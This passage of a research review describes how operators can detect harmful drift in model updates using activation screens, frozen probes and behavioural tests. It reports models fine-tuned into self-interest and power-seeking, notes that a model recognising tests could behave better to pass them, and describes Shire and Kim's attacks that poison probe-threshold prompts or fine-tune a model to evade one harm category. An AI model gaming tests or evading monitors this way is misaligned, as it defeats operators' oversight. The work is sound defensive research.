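Kaplan also computed the smallest drift that the test would detect 80 per cent of the time. For self-interest, this was about 3 percentage points when Qwen reasoned before answering, and 6.5 to 11 points for Qwen without reasoning and for Llama 3.1 8B. For harmful requests it was 11 to 23 points. Halving these figures would take four times as many questions. A better labelling model would help little, since labelling errors caused only 2 to 16 per cent of the variability in the self-interest comparisons.

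Kaplan produced drift of different sizes by fine-tuning the models on 6,000 medical answers and varying the share that was subtly harmful. This table compares each Qwen version with the one trained only on correct answers. The last row gives the movement along the power-seeking direction as a percentage of the movement in the version trained only on harmful answers.

| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
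|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest drift with reasoning, points | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Self-interest drift without reasoning, points | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Movement along power-seeking direction | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |

The version trained on 75 per cent harmful answers would have passed a behavioural test with reasoning on. Its drift was within 3 points of zero, leaving aside differences of up to about 3 points between servers. The same weights gave 30 points fewer aligned answers with reasoning off. In a separate experiment, about 256 tokens of reasoning reduced this version's drift from 21 points to 5. A behavioural test that uses only one setting can therefore wrongly dismiss a correct internal alarm, so operators who sometimes shorten or disable reasoning need to test those settings too.

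To decide whether to release an update, an operator should compare it with the version now in service. Comparing it with a version trained on correct advice isolates the effect of the harmful content but misses any damage done by fine-tuning itself. Fine-tuning on correct advice lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests by 19 percentage points in Llama and 31 points in Qwen without reasoning.

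A single overall score can hide a change in one trait. In a preliminary run, the average over seven traits fell by only 2.6 points, within the noise, while self-interest fell by about 18. All the questions looked like tests, so a model that recognised them as tests and deliberately behaved better could pass. Kaplan tested only two fairly small models and did not test deliberate concealment.

### A sequence for checking an update

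These results suggest the following order of work:

1. **Store the references.** Before the update, save the reference prompts as exact token sequences, along with the old model's activations and probe scores. Keep harmless prompts from the population that set each probe's threshold, and labelled harmful prompts for each category that matters. Choose in advance which functional changes would block a release.
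2. **Screen the activations.** Run the stored prompts through the new model and compare a few distance metrics with the null distribution from accepted updates. Check the displacement of individual prompts, in case one outlier dominates.
3. **Measure the probes at their thresholds.** Use the same activations to count how many harmless and harmful prompts each frozen probe flags, apply the estimated-rate check and compute AUROC. Do this even if the screen raises no alarm, because distance metrics can miss damage to a probe.
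4. **Test behaviour.** Run a behavioural test if either check raises an alarm, and for every major release. Sample each answer more than once, include every reasoning setting in use, and report the smallest drift the test could detect.
5. **Repair or roll back.** If the model behaves acceptably, repair any damaged probe. If the model itself behaves unacceptably, return to the old version, since repairing the probe would not fix the model. After any repair, measure the error rates again on prompts that the repair did not use.

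The stored prompts need protection from tampering. In Shire and Kim's experiments, an attacker who controlled 10 of the 1,000 stored harmless prompts could replace them with the harmful prompts that the probe scored highest. A threshold for 1 per cent false positives lies near the tenth-highest stored score, so these ten prompts pushed it above almost all other prompts' scores. After the operator re-set the threshold, the probe missed more than 98 per cent of harmful prompts in all nine tests.

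An attacker who controls the update can also target a single category of harm. Shire and Kim fine-tuned a model to lower the probe's scores on one category at a time. For one of three categories, detection fell by at least 10 percentage points in three of five attempts without triggering the AUROC rule or the estimated-rate check. A further check on 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category caught all three of those attempts. Shire and Kim designed that check after seeing the attack, and it would protect only the categories it covers, and only while the prompts stay secret.

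For the behavioural test, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose running a permanent set of requests and a fresh set at every update, and counting how many outcomes change. They treat a changed outcome as a reason to inspect the request, because the new answer may be better. The fresh set would partly make up for the narrow coverage of fixed prompts, but they have not tested this.

Researchers have tested several of the steps separately, but nobody has tested the whole sequence:

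| Step | Tested | Still inference |
|---|---|---|
| Activation screen | Raju compared metrics on random damage, quantisation and untrained adapters | That thresholds from accepted updates hold for later ones |
| Probe rates | Shire and Kim tested them on 16 public updates | That they work as well on larger models and after quantisation |
| Behavioural test | Kaplan tested it on deliberate fine-tunes of two models | That it detects drift in vendors' updates |
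| Repair | Shire and Kim restored false-positive rates with new thresholds | That the rules for choosing between repair and rollback work |

The trait monitor of Nghiem and colleagues is the closest test of using internal drift to decide when to run a behavioural evaluation, but its low error rates don't apply to a simple distance metric. The monitor also failed when the starting model was already misaligned, and recalibration did not make it reliable. An operator therefore has to test the old model's behaviour before using its activations as the baseline.
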